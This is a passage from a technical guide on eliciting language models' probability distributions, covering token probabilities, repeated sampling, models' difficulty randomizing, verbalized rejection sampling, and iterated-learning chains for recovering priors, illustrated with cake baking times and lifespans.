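Yan and colleagues developed this calculation for training. They fine-tuned models on measurements, some of which were only bounds, such as the running time of a program that someone stopped before it finished. The calculation also works on a model without that training, but the rescaling can then mislead because it hides how much probability the model gave to replies that were not digits. That probability may be large, since few people write a baking time as "035".

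Rescaling at every digit can give a different result from rescaling once at the end. Suppose a model gives "3" and "4" a probability of 0.5 each. After "4" it always writes another digit, but after "3" it does so half the time and otherwise writes something invalid. Rescaling at each position makes the thirties and forties equally likely. Rescaling once at the end gives the thirties 0.25/0.75, or one third, which matches what a researcher would get by sampling replies and throwing out the invalid ones.

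### Option labels for events

For an event, the researcher can label each possible outcome and ask the model for one label. A prompt might ask whether a random recipe from a website needs more than 35 minutes, with "A" for yes and "B" for no. The researcher reads the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token of the model's answer and divides each by their sum. The table below shows two invented results.

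| First token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "A" (yes) | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| "B" (no) | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Anything else | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Yes, after rescaling | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both prompts give 75% for yes, but the second figure is nearly useless. With that prompt, the model would start 92% of its replies with a token other than the option labels, such as "It" or "Most", and those replies could mean yes, no or a refusal. The share of replies that mean yes could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 98%. With the first prompt, it must be between 72% and 76%. Anyone who reports a probability calculated from option labels should also report the labels' total probability.

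*Look at the Text* (2024) points out that researchers had good reasons to use label probabilities with earlier models. Some of those models could only choose among the given options, and base models such as GPT-3 followed instructions too poorly for their text to be interpretable. Instruction-tuned models write readable answers, but these can contradict the label probabilities, as the paper shows with an example from Llama 2 7B Chat. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented the written answers of instruction-tuned models. They also depended more on the format of the prompt than the written answers did, and favored particular options more strongly. The paper particularly doubts their use for sensitive questions, which models often refuse to answer.

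One way to reduce a model's preference for a label or position is to ask again with the options in a different order and average the results. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, did this when they had models compare two texts.

In the worst case, a model picks the same label for almost every question. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) recommends plotting how often the model picks each label before concluding that it cannot do a task. If it nearly always picks the same one, a small set of questions without known answers is enough to estimate a correction to the scores, which can recover correct answers hidden by the preference for that label. The correction is riskier when the goal is a subjective distribution, because the model may really consider the same outcome likely in most of the questions. Shuffling the labels can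 distinguish the two cases, since a model that really expects an outcome should still pick it under a new label.

Another option is to score the full text of each answer instead of its label. *JET* (2026) does this with teacher forcing and normalizes over the model's whole vocabulary at every token, so the scores are the model's own probabilities. Scoring the text avoids a preference for the letter "A" but favors shorter answers. Every extra token multiplies the probability by another number below 1, so "No" has an advantage over "Yes, in most cases". The answers should therefore be about equally long and equally natural. *My Answer is C* compared written answers only with first-token scores, and it calls for similar comparisons with the scores of whole answers.

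### When the reading fails

**Several digits in one token.** *Benford's Curse* (2025) reports that Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 split numbers into single digits, while Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 can put several digits in one token. If "35" is a single token, multiplying the probability of "3" by the probability of "5" after it gives the probability of a spelling that the model almost never uses. The result is close to zero even if the model nearly always answers 35. Running each candidate answer through the model's own tokenizer first avoids this error. Bins need extra care because after "35." the model may write "2", "25" or "250", which all belong to the bin from 35.2 to 35.3.

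A model can write the same answer in several ways, such as "thirty-five", "about 35" or "35" with a space in front. If the researcher counts only "35", the total probability of valid answers comes out too low. This also distorts comparisons between numbers when some are more likely than others to be written as words, such as "an hour" for 60 minutes. It helps to ask the model to answer only in digits, and the researcher can add up the probabilities of the remaining spellings by hand. The researcher can usually tell which spellings matter by looking at the most probable first tokens.

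Some interfaces return only the most probable tokens at each position, and others return no probabilities. A token missing from the list may still have some probability. If the 20 listed tokens add up to 0.97, a missing one could have up to 0.03, or up to the probability of the least likely listed token if that is lower. Each list also depends on the tokens the model has already written. If it wrote "1" and then "8", the second list shows what could follow "1", so it doesn't give the probability of 23.

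Montero-Porras and colleagues could only use models that exposed token probabilities. They used seven, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B, and requested the top five tokens from each. For analyses that needed a full distribution, they excluded results where the valid answers among those tokens had a total probability below 0.90. This rule is sensible, but it favors models that are nearly certain of one number. A model that spread its probability evenly over ten numbers would always be excluded, because its top five tokens would total at most 0.50.

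The way a company serves a model can also affect its answers, so token probabilities from one provider may not describe the answers a user gets from another. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of models that judge whether evidence supports a claim, the researchers could not get token probabilities for the open model gpt-oss-120b from their usual provider. When they switched providers and sent the same prompts, 62 of 279 verdicts changed.

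**Reasoning before the answer.** In the same study, the model had to write its reasoning before choosing among four verdicts. The reasoning had already settled the answer, so the model gave the verdict it wrote a probability of almost 1 every time. Across the 279 replies, the median was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In 57 replies, the model decided for or against a claim although the reference answer was that the evidence conflicted, and "Conflicting" was not among the top 20 tokens in any of them.

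Asking for a single letter didn't help either. The most likely alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and fragments of words, and the other three letters each had a probability below one in 20 billion (log probabilities between −24 and −30). Instruction tuning can widen the gap between the top two token scores, so the token probabilities may contain almost no information about the alternatives even when the model replies without reasoning.

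Reasoning sometimes narrows the spread without removing it. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score texts from 1 to 9 and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. On one benchmark, the average standard deviation of the token distribution was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. The lost spread was useful, because when Wang and colleagues used the mean as the score, they predicted which text people preferred more accurately without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. The mean also did better than the most probable score in 92 of 120 cases.

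The token distribution after some reasoning is conditional on that particular reasoning. If $r$ stands for a reasoning text, the distribution for the question as a whole is

$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{answer} \mid r)$$

Suppose a model reasons ten times about how long a cake takes to bake. It concludes 35 minutes seven times and 45 minutes three times, each time with near certainty at the final token. The average of the ten token distributions gives 35 a probability of about 0.7 and 45 about 0.3, while any single distribution puts nearly all the probability on one answer.

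### Predicting the answers from internal states

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, tried to predict a model's numeric answers without having it write any. They gave Llama 2 7B a series of numbers and recorded its hidden states, the values it computes internally, at the last token before the next number. They then trained probes, small networks that take these states as input, to predict the mean, median and seven quantiles of the answers the model would give.

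To train the probes, they needed the model's actual answers, so they drew 100 for each series. The numbers ranged from thousandths to thousands, and ordinary training would have concentrated on the largest ones. Each probe therefore predicts the order of magnitude first and then the value relative to it. For the quantiles, they used the pinball loss. If $q$ is the predicted quantile, $\tau$ its level and $y$ one of the sampled answers, the loss is

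$$\max\big(\tau\,(y-q),\; (1-\tau)\,(q-y)\big)$$

For the 95% quantile, each unit by which an answer exceeds the prediction adds 0.95 to the loss, and each unit by which it falls short adds 0.05. The average loss is lowest when 5% of the answers are above the prediction, which makes the prediction the 95% quantile.

The probes identified the order of magnitude correctly more than 90% of the time. The hidden states therefore contain a good estimate of a number's size before the model has written enough digits to determine its length. On artificial series like those in the probes' training data, their 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's sampled answers, and their 95% intervals contained about 96%. The probe's mean predicted the next number in the series about as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 sampled answers.

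The probes did worse on unfamiliar data. When Piskorz and colleagues trained them on real series and tested them on other series from the same datasets, the 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the answers. This fell to 82.1% on datasets the probes had not seen, and to 67.7% for probes trained only on artificial series. A probe also works for only one model. Training requires 100 sampled answers for each of thousands of series, so the method is worthwhile only for someone with many similar questions. For a single question about cakes, drawing 100 answers takes much less computation.

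These percentages measure agreement with the model's own answers, not with the truth. If a model's answers center on 45 minutes for a website where the average cake takes 38, a perfect probe would predict 45. Piskorz and colleagues trained the probes to reproduce the output distribution, so a probe that predicts something else has made an error, not uncovered a separate belief inside the model. Piskorz and colleagues sampled the answers with a top-p of 0.95, which drops the least likely tokens, so the predicted tails may be thinner than those of the full token distribution.

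In *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context*, Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) added 99 special tokens to the input of Qwen3 models, one for each quantile, and trained the models on recorded outcomes, including how long Stack Overflow questions waited for an answer. The predicted quantiles are forecasts learned from those records, so they do not show what the model would have expected before the training.

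## Sampling many answers and counting them

Counting repeated answers works with any model that returns text, even if its token probabilities are unavailable or it reasons before answering. The counts are hard to interpret, however, because a model can repeat an answer for reasons unrelated to certainty.

### Collecting the answers

The prompt should ask for one value in a fixed format. For the cake, it might read:

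> I picked one recipe at random from the cake recipes on the website named below. How many minutes does it bake? Reply with one whole number and nothing else.

Every call has to start a new conversation so that the model's context doesn't contain its earlier answers. Some interfaces accept a random seed, which the researcher should leave unset because a fixed seed can make every call return the same answer.

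The temperature should be 1, with no truncation of unlikely tokens, but developers often recommend settings that narrow the distribution. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) ran Alibaba's Qwen3 models at the recommended temperature of 0.6, with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20, which keeps only the 20 most probable tokens. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for 35, 40 and 45 minutes, a temperature of 0.6 changes the probabilities to 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04. The first two now add up to more than 0.95, so top-p removes 45 and leaves 0.76 and 0.24. The researcher would never see 45, which originally had a one in ten chance, however many calls they made.

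Some replies will break the format. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) collected ratings from 0 to 5, recorded every reply that did not begin with a number, and repeated those calls with a looser format. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) counted invalid replies as a separate category. The second approach suits elicitation better because it shows how often the model gave no usable answer.

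### How many calls

If an answer has probability $p$ and the researcher makes $n$ independent calls, the standard error of its frequency is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an answer appears in 30% of 200 calls, the standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70/200), or about 0.03, so the model's probability of giving that answer is probably between 0.24 and 0.36. Halving the error takes four times as many calls. The last column of the table gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of an answer that never appeared.

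| Calls | Standard error of a frequency of 0.30 | Upper limit for an answer never seen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.102 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.003 |

*Moral Susceptibility* made 10 calls per question and the clinical study made 20. That is enough to estimate a rough average or find the majority answer, but not to estimate a distribution. The obvious reason for such small numbers is cost, since 10 calls for each of 30 questions and 100 personas already came to 30,000 requests per model.

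A similar limit applies to the whole curve. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative proportions in a sample and the cumulative probabilities of a target distribution. With 200 random draws from the target, this gap stays below 0.096 in 95% of samples, so 200 calls estimate all the cumulative probabilities simultaneously to within about 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses the 0.096 threshold as a benchmark.

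More calls reduce only this kind of error. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, write the expected error of $N$ separate calls as

$$\mathcal{E}(N) = \Delta + O(N^{-1/2})$$

The first term, $\Delta$, is the distance between the distribution the model draws from and the one it should draw from. The second term is sampling noise, which shrinks with more calls, while $\Delta$ stays the same. In elicitation, nobody can calculate $\Delta$, because that requires knowing the model's expectations, which are unknown.

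### Lists of draws in one reply

Asking for 200 values in one reply costs much less than making 200 calls, but the values in the list depend on one another. When Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1,024 random digits at once, the digits repeated in a pattern about every ten values. Lists meant to be drawn from a normal distribution always began with numbers in a very narrow range, and the models often failed to produce the requested number of values.

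Another setup used separate calls, each with a prompt that listed all the values so far. The model then gave each digit about equally often, but tended to move away from the value it had just given. When the prompt showed only the last value, the model alternated between low digits and 7.

When a model lists many answers in a single response, the list can have good proportions overall because the model balances later values against earlier ones. The standard error formula assumes independent draws, so it does not apply to such a list. Some interfaces return several separate completions for one request, and these are independent because the model generates each one without seeing the others.

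### Sampling the reasoning too

If the model reasons before answering, each call samples a new line of reasoning along with the answer, so the counts average over many lines of reasoning. Gu and colleagues relied mainly on counts because the token probabilities at the end of a single reply reflect only one.

The reasoning can also add variation that has little to do with the estimate. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 for random numbers and read its reasoning. The reasoning covered up to about 40 candidates in a single call, and the number it seemed to settle on often differed from the model's answer. Gu and colleagues show a similar case, in which the summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning ends with 3 but the reply is 8. A researcher who saves the reasoning along with the answers can check how much of the spread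 comes from such mismatches.

### Why a narrow spread is ambiguous

Suppose a model's distribution for the cake has a median of 35 minutes and a 95% quantile of 60. The median minimizes expected absolute error, so a model that gives its best estimate should answer 35 in all 200 replies, even though it gives a 5% chance to times above 60. Mentioning a randomly picked recipe doesn't prevent this, because 35 is still the best guess for it.

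A model can also repeat the same mistake across samples. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) generated three more answers to each trivia question in a set. All three repeated the original mistake on four of the nine questions DeepSeek got wrong and two of the eight Claude Sonnet got wrong. These samples are small, but *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found the same problem on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Everyone who ran the test found that GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in 28% of cases. The answer key may have been wrong for some of those questions, and some of the agreement came from a preference for certain option positions.

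*Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) uses repeated calls to collect recipe data and treats a tight cluster of answers as a sign of a stable answer distribution. It also makes the stronger claim that sampling "exposes the model's uncertainty structure". The first interpretation is safer because the counts directly measure only stability. The clinical study calls its own measure "answer stability".

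Asking for several estimates in one reply doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment in Jhang's test of weighted estimates, a configuration named "codex" gave estimates with no spread in all 240 calls, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a median spread of 6.6 percentage points. In Jhang's comparison of hearsay and fact, five configurations narrowed their spread by 10% to 18% after new information, as uncertainty should, but two small local models did not show this pattern. Jhang had no independent measure of uncertainty to compare with either result.

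### Can models draw at random when told to?

If models could sample from any distribution on request, a researcher could tell them to sample from their own subjective distribution. Several studies have tested a simpler case, in which the prompt states the distribution.

Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate calls for each. They used a temperature of 1 and compared the answers with the target distribution, using a statistical test that a perfect sampler would fail about 1% of the time. Ten models failed all 15 distributions. Llama 4 Scout passed one, a coin that gives 1 with a probability of 0.7. When the models wrote all 1,000 values in one reply, the median pass rate was 7%, and the best model, GPT-4o, passed six of the 15.

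The deviations were large, though with 1,000 draws a model can fail because of one too small to matter in practice. Zhao and colleagues also report the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the answers would have to move to match the target. On the 0.7 coin, the distance for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro was 0.32, about what a model would get by always answering 1. For random numbers between 0 and 1, most models had a distance of 0.15 to 0.20, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

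The problem also appeared when the numbers were part of ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to describe people whose heights followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The heights in the models' descriptions had standard deviations between 0.9 and 5.6 cm.

Gu and colleagues made 1,024 separate calls per test with models from the Qwen3, Gemini and OLMo 3 families and also found large deviations from the target. In one test, the model chose which of four servers to inspect and was told to pick each equally often. If the choices were perfectly random, an attacker who knew the model's habits would succeed 75% of the time. Against three Gemini models, the success rate was between 96.6% and 99.9%, because each model almost never inspected one of the servers.

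Newer models are not necessarily better. Guo and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for numbers between 0 and 1 and measured a KS statistic of 0.717, which is above their threshold of 0.096 and about what a model would get by answering 0.72 every time.

Changing the temperature did not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues tried four temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 with GPT-4o and Gemma 3, and the models passed only one of the 120 tests with separate calls. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures above 2 and got many unreadable replies and still no correct distribution.

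Reasoning helped in some cases. Without it, Qwen3-8B answered 42 every time when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. With reasoning, its answers varied, but not in the right proportions. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) varied the length of the reasoning up to 500 words. Longer reasoning slightly improved the coin flips of Llama 3.1 70B, but did not consistently improve those of GPT-4.1-nano or Qwen2.5.

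Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code. The code usually called a random number function without setting a seed, and the answers were nearly identical, probably because each run started from the same fixed state. Telling the models to seed the generator with the current time fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models did not always follow the instruction.

The models did much better when the prompt contained a random number generated outside the model, which they only had to convert to the target distribution with ordinary arithmetic. Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters then passed the tests for both random digits and a normal distribution. So the models could work with the target distribution but had failed to generate the randomness.

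### Verbalized rejection sampling

Xiao and colleagues studied the simplest case, a coin flip where the prompt states the probability of a 1. They tested four models on 101 probabilities from 0 to 1, with 100 calls for each. The share of 1s in Llama 3.1's answers differed from the stated probability by about 0.20 on average across four wordings of the prompt. The average error was 0.25 with the worst wording and about 0.12 with the best, which stated the probabilities of both outcomes. A coin with exactly the stated probability would miss by about 0.03 by chance.

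Their remedy, verbalized rejection sampling, adapts a standard statistical method. A program outside the model proposes a value by flipping a fair coin. The prompt describes the target distribution, the fair coin and the proposed value, and the model replies only whether to accept it. The program discards rejected values and repeats the process until it has enough accepted ones. If $P$ is the target, $Q$ the distribution of proposals and $M$ the largest ratio of $P$ to $Q$, the model should accept a value $x$ with probability

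$$A(x) = \frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)}$$

Suppose the target is 1 with probability 0.7. The largest ratio is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, so the model should accept every proposed 1 and about 43% of the proposed 0s (0.3/(1.4 × 0.5)).

The model still has to make a random choice, but its errors affect the result less. If it accepts 60% of the zeros instead of 43%, ones make up 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5% of the accepted values instead of 70%. A 17-point error in the acceptance rate therefore causes only a 7.5-point error in the result. The advantage is greatest when the target is close to the proposals.

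With this method, Llama 3.1's average error fell from 0.20 to 0.06, and the error fell by more than half in most combinations of model and wording. Part of the gain came from the prompt, since Llama's error was 0.12 even when the program always proposed a 1, which removed the outside randomness. Telling the model to calculate $M$ correctly did not help the full method, so better arithmetic does not explain the improvement.

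Guo and colleagues use no outside randomness. They have the model write two random strings of 16 characters, shuffle each one and compare them position by position. Each comparison gives a 0 or a 1, and the model converts the 16 digits into a number between 0 and 1. A single string would be a poor source of randomness, since Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters, but comparing two strings cancels much of the preference for particular characters. For numbers between 0 and 1, the method lowered Claude Opus 4.6's KS statistic from 0.717 to 0.141 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.332 to 0.082.

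### Randomness and expectations

All of these tests gave the model a target distribution, so they measure whether it can randomize. A model that cannot simulate a fair coin may still have sensible expectations about cakes, and a model that samples perfectly from a given distribution may state a bad one when asked for its own.

The remedies don't help with elicitation. Verbalized rejection sampling needs the target distribution in the prompt, but a researcher who already has the model's distribution for the baking time has finished the elicitation and can draw from it with any computer. The remedies are useful for simulations, in which the model has to act randomly as part of a larger task.

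The tests matter for how a researcher words the question. The answers to an instruction such as "draw a baking time at random from your own distribution" depend on both the model's expectations and its ability to randomize. If they cluster at 35 minutes, the researcher can't tell which one caused it. A plain question about one recipe avoids the instruction to randomize, but may lead the model to repeat its best estimate.

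### Checks to run on the counts

**Favorite and round numbers.** Coronado-Blázquez made 75,600 calls to six models in seven languages, asking for random numbers. The models mostly chose 3 between 1 and 5, and 7 between 1 and 10. Between 1 and 100, common choices were 37, 42, 47 and 73, and the models avoided both ends of the range. Recipes rarely give baking times of 37 or 47 minutes, so a peak there in a model's sampled baking times suggests a preference for those numbers rather than a belief about how long the cake takes.

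Round numbers are harder to judge, because recipe writers also favor them. One check is to ask for a clock time. If a cake goes into the oven at 2:07 and the model's estimate is 35 minutes, the answers should peak at 2:42. Peaks at 2:40 and 2:45 would mean that the model rounds whatever number it writes. The language of the prompt can also matter. In Japanese, the number between 1 and 5 that Gemini 2.0 gave most often was 1 instead of 3, so it is worth repeating some calls in a second language.

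The order of the options can affect which one a model picks. When Gu and colleagues asked models to choose randomly from left, right, up, down and fire, the models favored "up". When the researchers moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, the models favored "left" and "right". Anyone sampling answers should therefore shuffle the options on every call, record the order, and count the answers by both content and position.

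Averaging over the orders can hide a position bias, so the answers also need to be counted by position. A model that always picks the first of three baking-time ranges would give each range a frequency of one third after shuffling, which looks like real uncertainty. Counting by position would show that the model picked the first option every time.

**A control prompt with a known answer.** The researcher can run the same number of calls, with the same settings and format, on a question whose probabilities are certain. For example:

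> A bag holds 30 red balls and 70 blue balls. I drew one at random. What color is it? Reply with one word.

If the model answers in proportion to the probabilities, about 24% to 36% of 200 replies should be "red". If all 200 are "blue", the model is giving the most likely answer every time, and it may well be doing the same for the cake. In that case, the counts show only its most likely answer, and a stated distribution is a better source for the spread. Passing this control is weaker evidence than failing it, because the control prompt states the proportions and the cake prompt does not.

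A second control can detect spread that shouldn't be there. If the prompt quotes a recipe that says to bake the cake for exactly 35 minutes and then asks for the baking time, every reply should be 35. Any other answer comes from misreading or from the sampling settings, and the same errors probably affect the counts for the real question.

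## Recovering a prior from chains of predictions

To predict how long a 20-year-old man will live, a model has to combine his age with a prior over male lifespans. Iterated learning recovers this prior by using each prediction to produce the data for the next question. The result is called an in-context prior, meaning one implied by the model's predictions rather than stated directly. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any model.

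### The lifespan chain

The researcher gives the model a man's current age and asks what age he will reach. A program then draws a new age at random between 1 and the answer, and asks the same question about a man of that age in a new conversation. Zhu and Griffiths illustrate the procedure with these three steps:

| Step | Age in the prompt | Model's answer | New age drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 65 | 51 (from 1 to 65) |
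| 2 | 51 | 78 | 32 (from 1 to 78) |
| 3 | 32 | 89 | 11 (from 1 to 89) |

The fourth prompt would ask about an 11-year-old. The early answers still depend on the starting age, so the researcher discards them. Neighboring answers in a chain are also related, so the simplest approach is to run many chains and keep the last answer from each.

### Why the chain reaches the prior

Let $h$ be the lifespan and $d$ the age in the prompt. Each step makes two random draws, one by the model and one by the program:

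$$h_t \sim p(h \mid d_{t-1}), \qquad d_t \sim p(d \mid h_t)$$

The model draws a lifespan from its posterior given the age, and the program draws an age from the likelihood given the lifespan. Repeatedly redrawing each variable given the other is called Gibbs sampling.

Suppose the answer at some step already follows the prior $p(h)$. Drawing an age from $p(d \mid h)$ then produces a pair with the joint distribution $p(d \mid h)\,p(h)$, in which the age by itself follows $p(d)$. The next answer, $h'$, comes from the posterior for that age, so its distribution is

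$$\sum_d p(h' \mid d)\,p(d) = \sum_d p(h', d) = p(h')$$

The next answer therefore follows the prior too, and so do all later ones.

A small example with invented figures shows how the chain reaches the prior from a different starting point. Suppose men live to either 50 or 80, with prior probabilities of 20% and 80%. A man over 50 must live to 80. For a younger man, the weights for 50 and 80 are 0.2/50 = 0.004 and 0.8/80 = 0.010, which rescale to 28.6% and 71.4%. After an answer of 50, the next age is always below 50, so the next answer is 50 with probability 0.286. After an answer of 80, the next age is below 50 with probability 50/80 = 0.625, so the next answer is 50 with probability 0.625 × 0.286, or about 0.18. The table shows the probability that the chain's answer is 50 after each step.

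| Steps | Chain started at 50 | Chain started at 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.179 |
| 2 | 0.209 | 0.198 |
| 3 | 0.201 | 0.200 |

Both chains approach the prior probability of 0.2. In general, a chain approaches the prior if it can move between all possible values and does not cycle through them in a fixed order.

This result comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. Griffiths and Kalish showed in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* that a chain of Bayesian learners converges to the prior they share. *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (2024) lists studies that used such chains to recover people's priors about facial features, color names and the strength of causes. It also lists two studies from 2022 that applied such chains to language models.

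The derivation relies on five assumptions:

- The model has the same prior at every step. Its weights don't change and every call is a new conversation, so this one is fairly safe as long as the rest of the prompt stays the same.
- The model combines its prior with the data by Bayes's rule. Gupta, Corona and colleagues, in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models broadly do this with coin flips.
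- The model and the program use the same likelihood.
- Each answer is a random draw from the posterior, which is why the temperature should be 1.
- The chain runs long enough to forget its starting value.

The lifespan prompt shows how easily the third assumption can fail. The program gives every age up to the lifespan the same probability, so a model with this likelihood has to divide each lifespan's prior probability by its length, as in the example. But the prompt is about a random man of a given age, and a life table gives different probabilities for his lifespan. Men who die at 50 and men who die at 80 all spend one year being 20, so learning that a man is 20 doesn't make either lifespan more likely. A model that followed the life table would predict 50 for 20% of men under 50, and the share of 50s in the chain would settle at 13.5% instead of 20%. In general, such a chain recovers the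 prior with every lifespan weighted by its length.

### What Zhu and Griffiths found

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each of their main tasks, using an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. They prompted the model to reply with only a single value. Each task took about 1,200 calls and produced 100 final answers, so a recovered prior has the same sampling noise as a count of 100 independent replies.

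Six tasks concerned everyday quantities: men's lifespans, movie grosses, the lengths of poems, pharaohs' reigns, movie running times and cake baking times. For cakes, the program drew each new oven-timer reading from between 0 and the last answer. Zhu and Griffiths estimated that the lifespan chains converged after two steps and the cake chains after three. They estimated ten steps for the poem chains and 11 for the movie-gross chains, which leaves almost no margin in a chain of 12.

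Earlier experiments had used chains to recover people's priors for the same six quantities. The peaks of GPT-4's distributions matched those of the human ones, but the comparison was only visual because the human data were available only as published figures. In the 2025 version of their paper, Zhu and Griffiths add that GPT-4's priors are often less variable than people's.

Another check used causal judgments in a story about genes and proteins. Each prompt gave the number of DNA fragments switched on out of 16 not exposed to a protein and out of 16 exposed to it. From these counts, GPT-4 estimated two strengths between 0 and 1, $w_0$ for the background causes and $w_1$ for the protein. If the protein promotes the gene, an exposed fragment is switched on with probability $1-(1-w_0)(1-w_1)$. If it suppresses the gene, the probability is $w_0(1-w_1)$. The program used the estimates in these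 formulas to generate the counts for the next prompt.

Zhu and Griffiths then tested whether the recovered prior could predict other answers. They asked GPT-4 for more causal judgments, now with 8, 16 or 32 fragments in each group, and compared its answers with the posterior means calculated from three priors. These were the recovered prior, a uniform prior, and the "sparse and strong" prior, which came from research on people and favors a few strong causes. The table gives the root-mean-square error for each.

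| Prior | Protein promotes the gene | Protein suppresses the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered from the chains | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Uniform | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Sparse and strong | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The recovered prior did slightly better than the uniform one in the first case and slightly worse in the second, with differences of 0.02 and 0.01. Its predictions correlated better with GPT-4's answers in both cases (0.86 against 0.85, and 0.79 against 0.72). Zhu and Griffiths conclude that they recovered GPT-4's prior, which is a strong claim when the first two differences are so small and have no margins of error.

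The test was also weak because, with 32 fragments in each group, the data largely determine the posterior, so any reasonable prior gives similar predictions. If GPT-4 samples from its posterior, as the chain requires, its answers will scatter around the posterior mean even when the prior is exactly right, so no prior could have brought the error close to zero.

**Speculative events.** Zhu and Griffiths also asked GPT-4 about superhuman AI, zero carbon emissions and a colony on Mars. When they asked directly, the responses were mostly either apologies for being unable to predict such things or wide ranges of dates. For the chains, they paired each event with an earlier one. For superhuman AI, they asked when AI might surpass people in all areas, supposing that it reaches human level by a certain year. The program then drew a new year for human-level AI between 2024 and GPT-4's answer. The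 final answers had medians of 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero emissions and 2050 for the Mars colony.

These medians may have little to do with when GPT-4 expected the events. Suppose a model always predicts superhuman AI ten years after human-level AI. The chain then settles at a median of about 2043, whether the model expects human-level AI in 2030 or in 2100, because the program supplies the date of human-level AI and the model only adds ten years. Drawing ages evenly makes sense in the lifespan chain, since a man passes through every age up to his death. There is no comparable reason to think human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in any year between 2024 and the arrival of superhuman AI. Zhu and Griffiths chose the uniform distribution to keep their assumptions to a minimum, but the derivation works only if the model assumes the same distribution.

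### Models that always give their best estimate

The derivation fails if the model returns its most probable answer instead of drawing from the posterior. In the example with two lifespans, 80 is the more probable answer at every age, so such a model returns 80 every time, and the chain gives a lifespan of 80 a prior probability of 100% instead of 80%. Models often repeat one answer across separate calls, even at a temperature of 1.

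*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows that the error can be much worse for coins. In its task, which comes from Zhu and Griffiths, the model reads the results of 10 flips and predicts the number of heads in 100 flips of the same coin. A program divides the answer by 100 to get the probability of heads, simulates 10 flips with that probability, and shows the model the new results.

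Suppose the model simply scales up the count it is given, so that 3 heads in 10 flips become 30 in 100. The program's next 10 flips give 3 heads on average, but they may give 2 or 5 by chance, and the model then scales up that number. Every chain eventually reaches a round with no heads or all heads. The model then predicts 0 or 100 heads in 100, so every later round has the same result.

The expected number of heads stays the same from step to step, so chains that start with 3 heads end at 10 heads 30% of the time and at 0 heads the other 70%. As a prior, this would mean that each coin always lands heads or always lands tails. Cui and Yu call this a "false prior" because it comes from the procedure, not from the model's prior about coins.

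Zhu and Griffiths had found this pattern with GPT-4, whose final answers were mostly close to 0 or 1. They interpreted it as GPT-4's prior and noted that it resembled the prior recovered from people. They list the coin chains as converged after one step, although they describe the answers as drifting gradually toward the extremes. In the causal task, they checked for convergence with a Mann–Whitney test, which mainly detects a shift of the whole distribution up or down. If they used the same test for the coins, it could easily have missed answers that moved from the middle toward both ends.

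**Changing the starting value.** A Gibbs sampler forgets where it started, while a model that scales up the data preserves the starting proportion. Cui and Yu therefore propose running the chains from different starting values and comparing where they end. They tried this on six models, with starting values from 0 to 10 heads:

| Model | Result of the coin chains |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Ends at the extremes, in proportions that depend on the start |
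| GPT-4o | Almost always ends at all heads |
| Gemma 2 2B | Avoids all heads |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku | Centered on 0.5 from every start |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly low values from every start |

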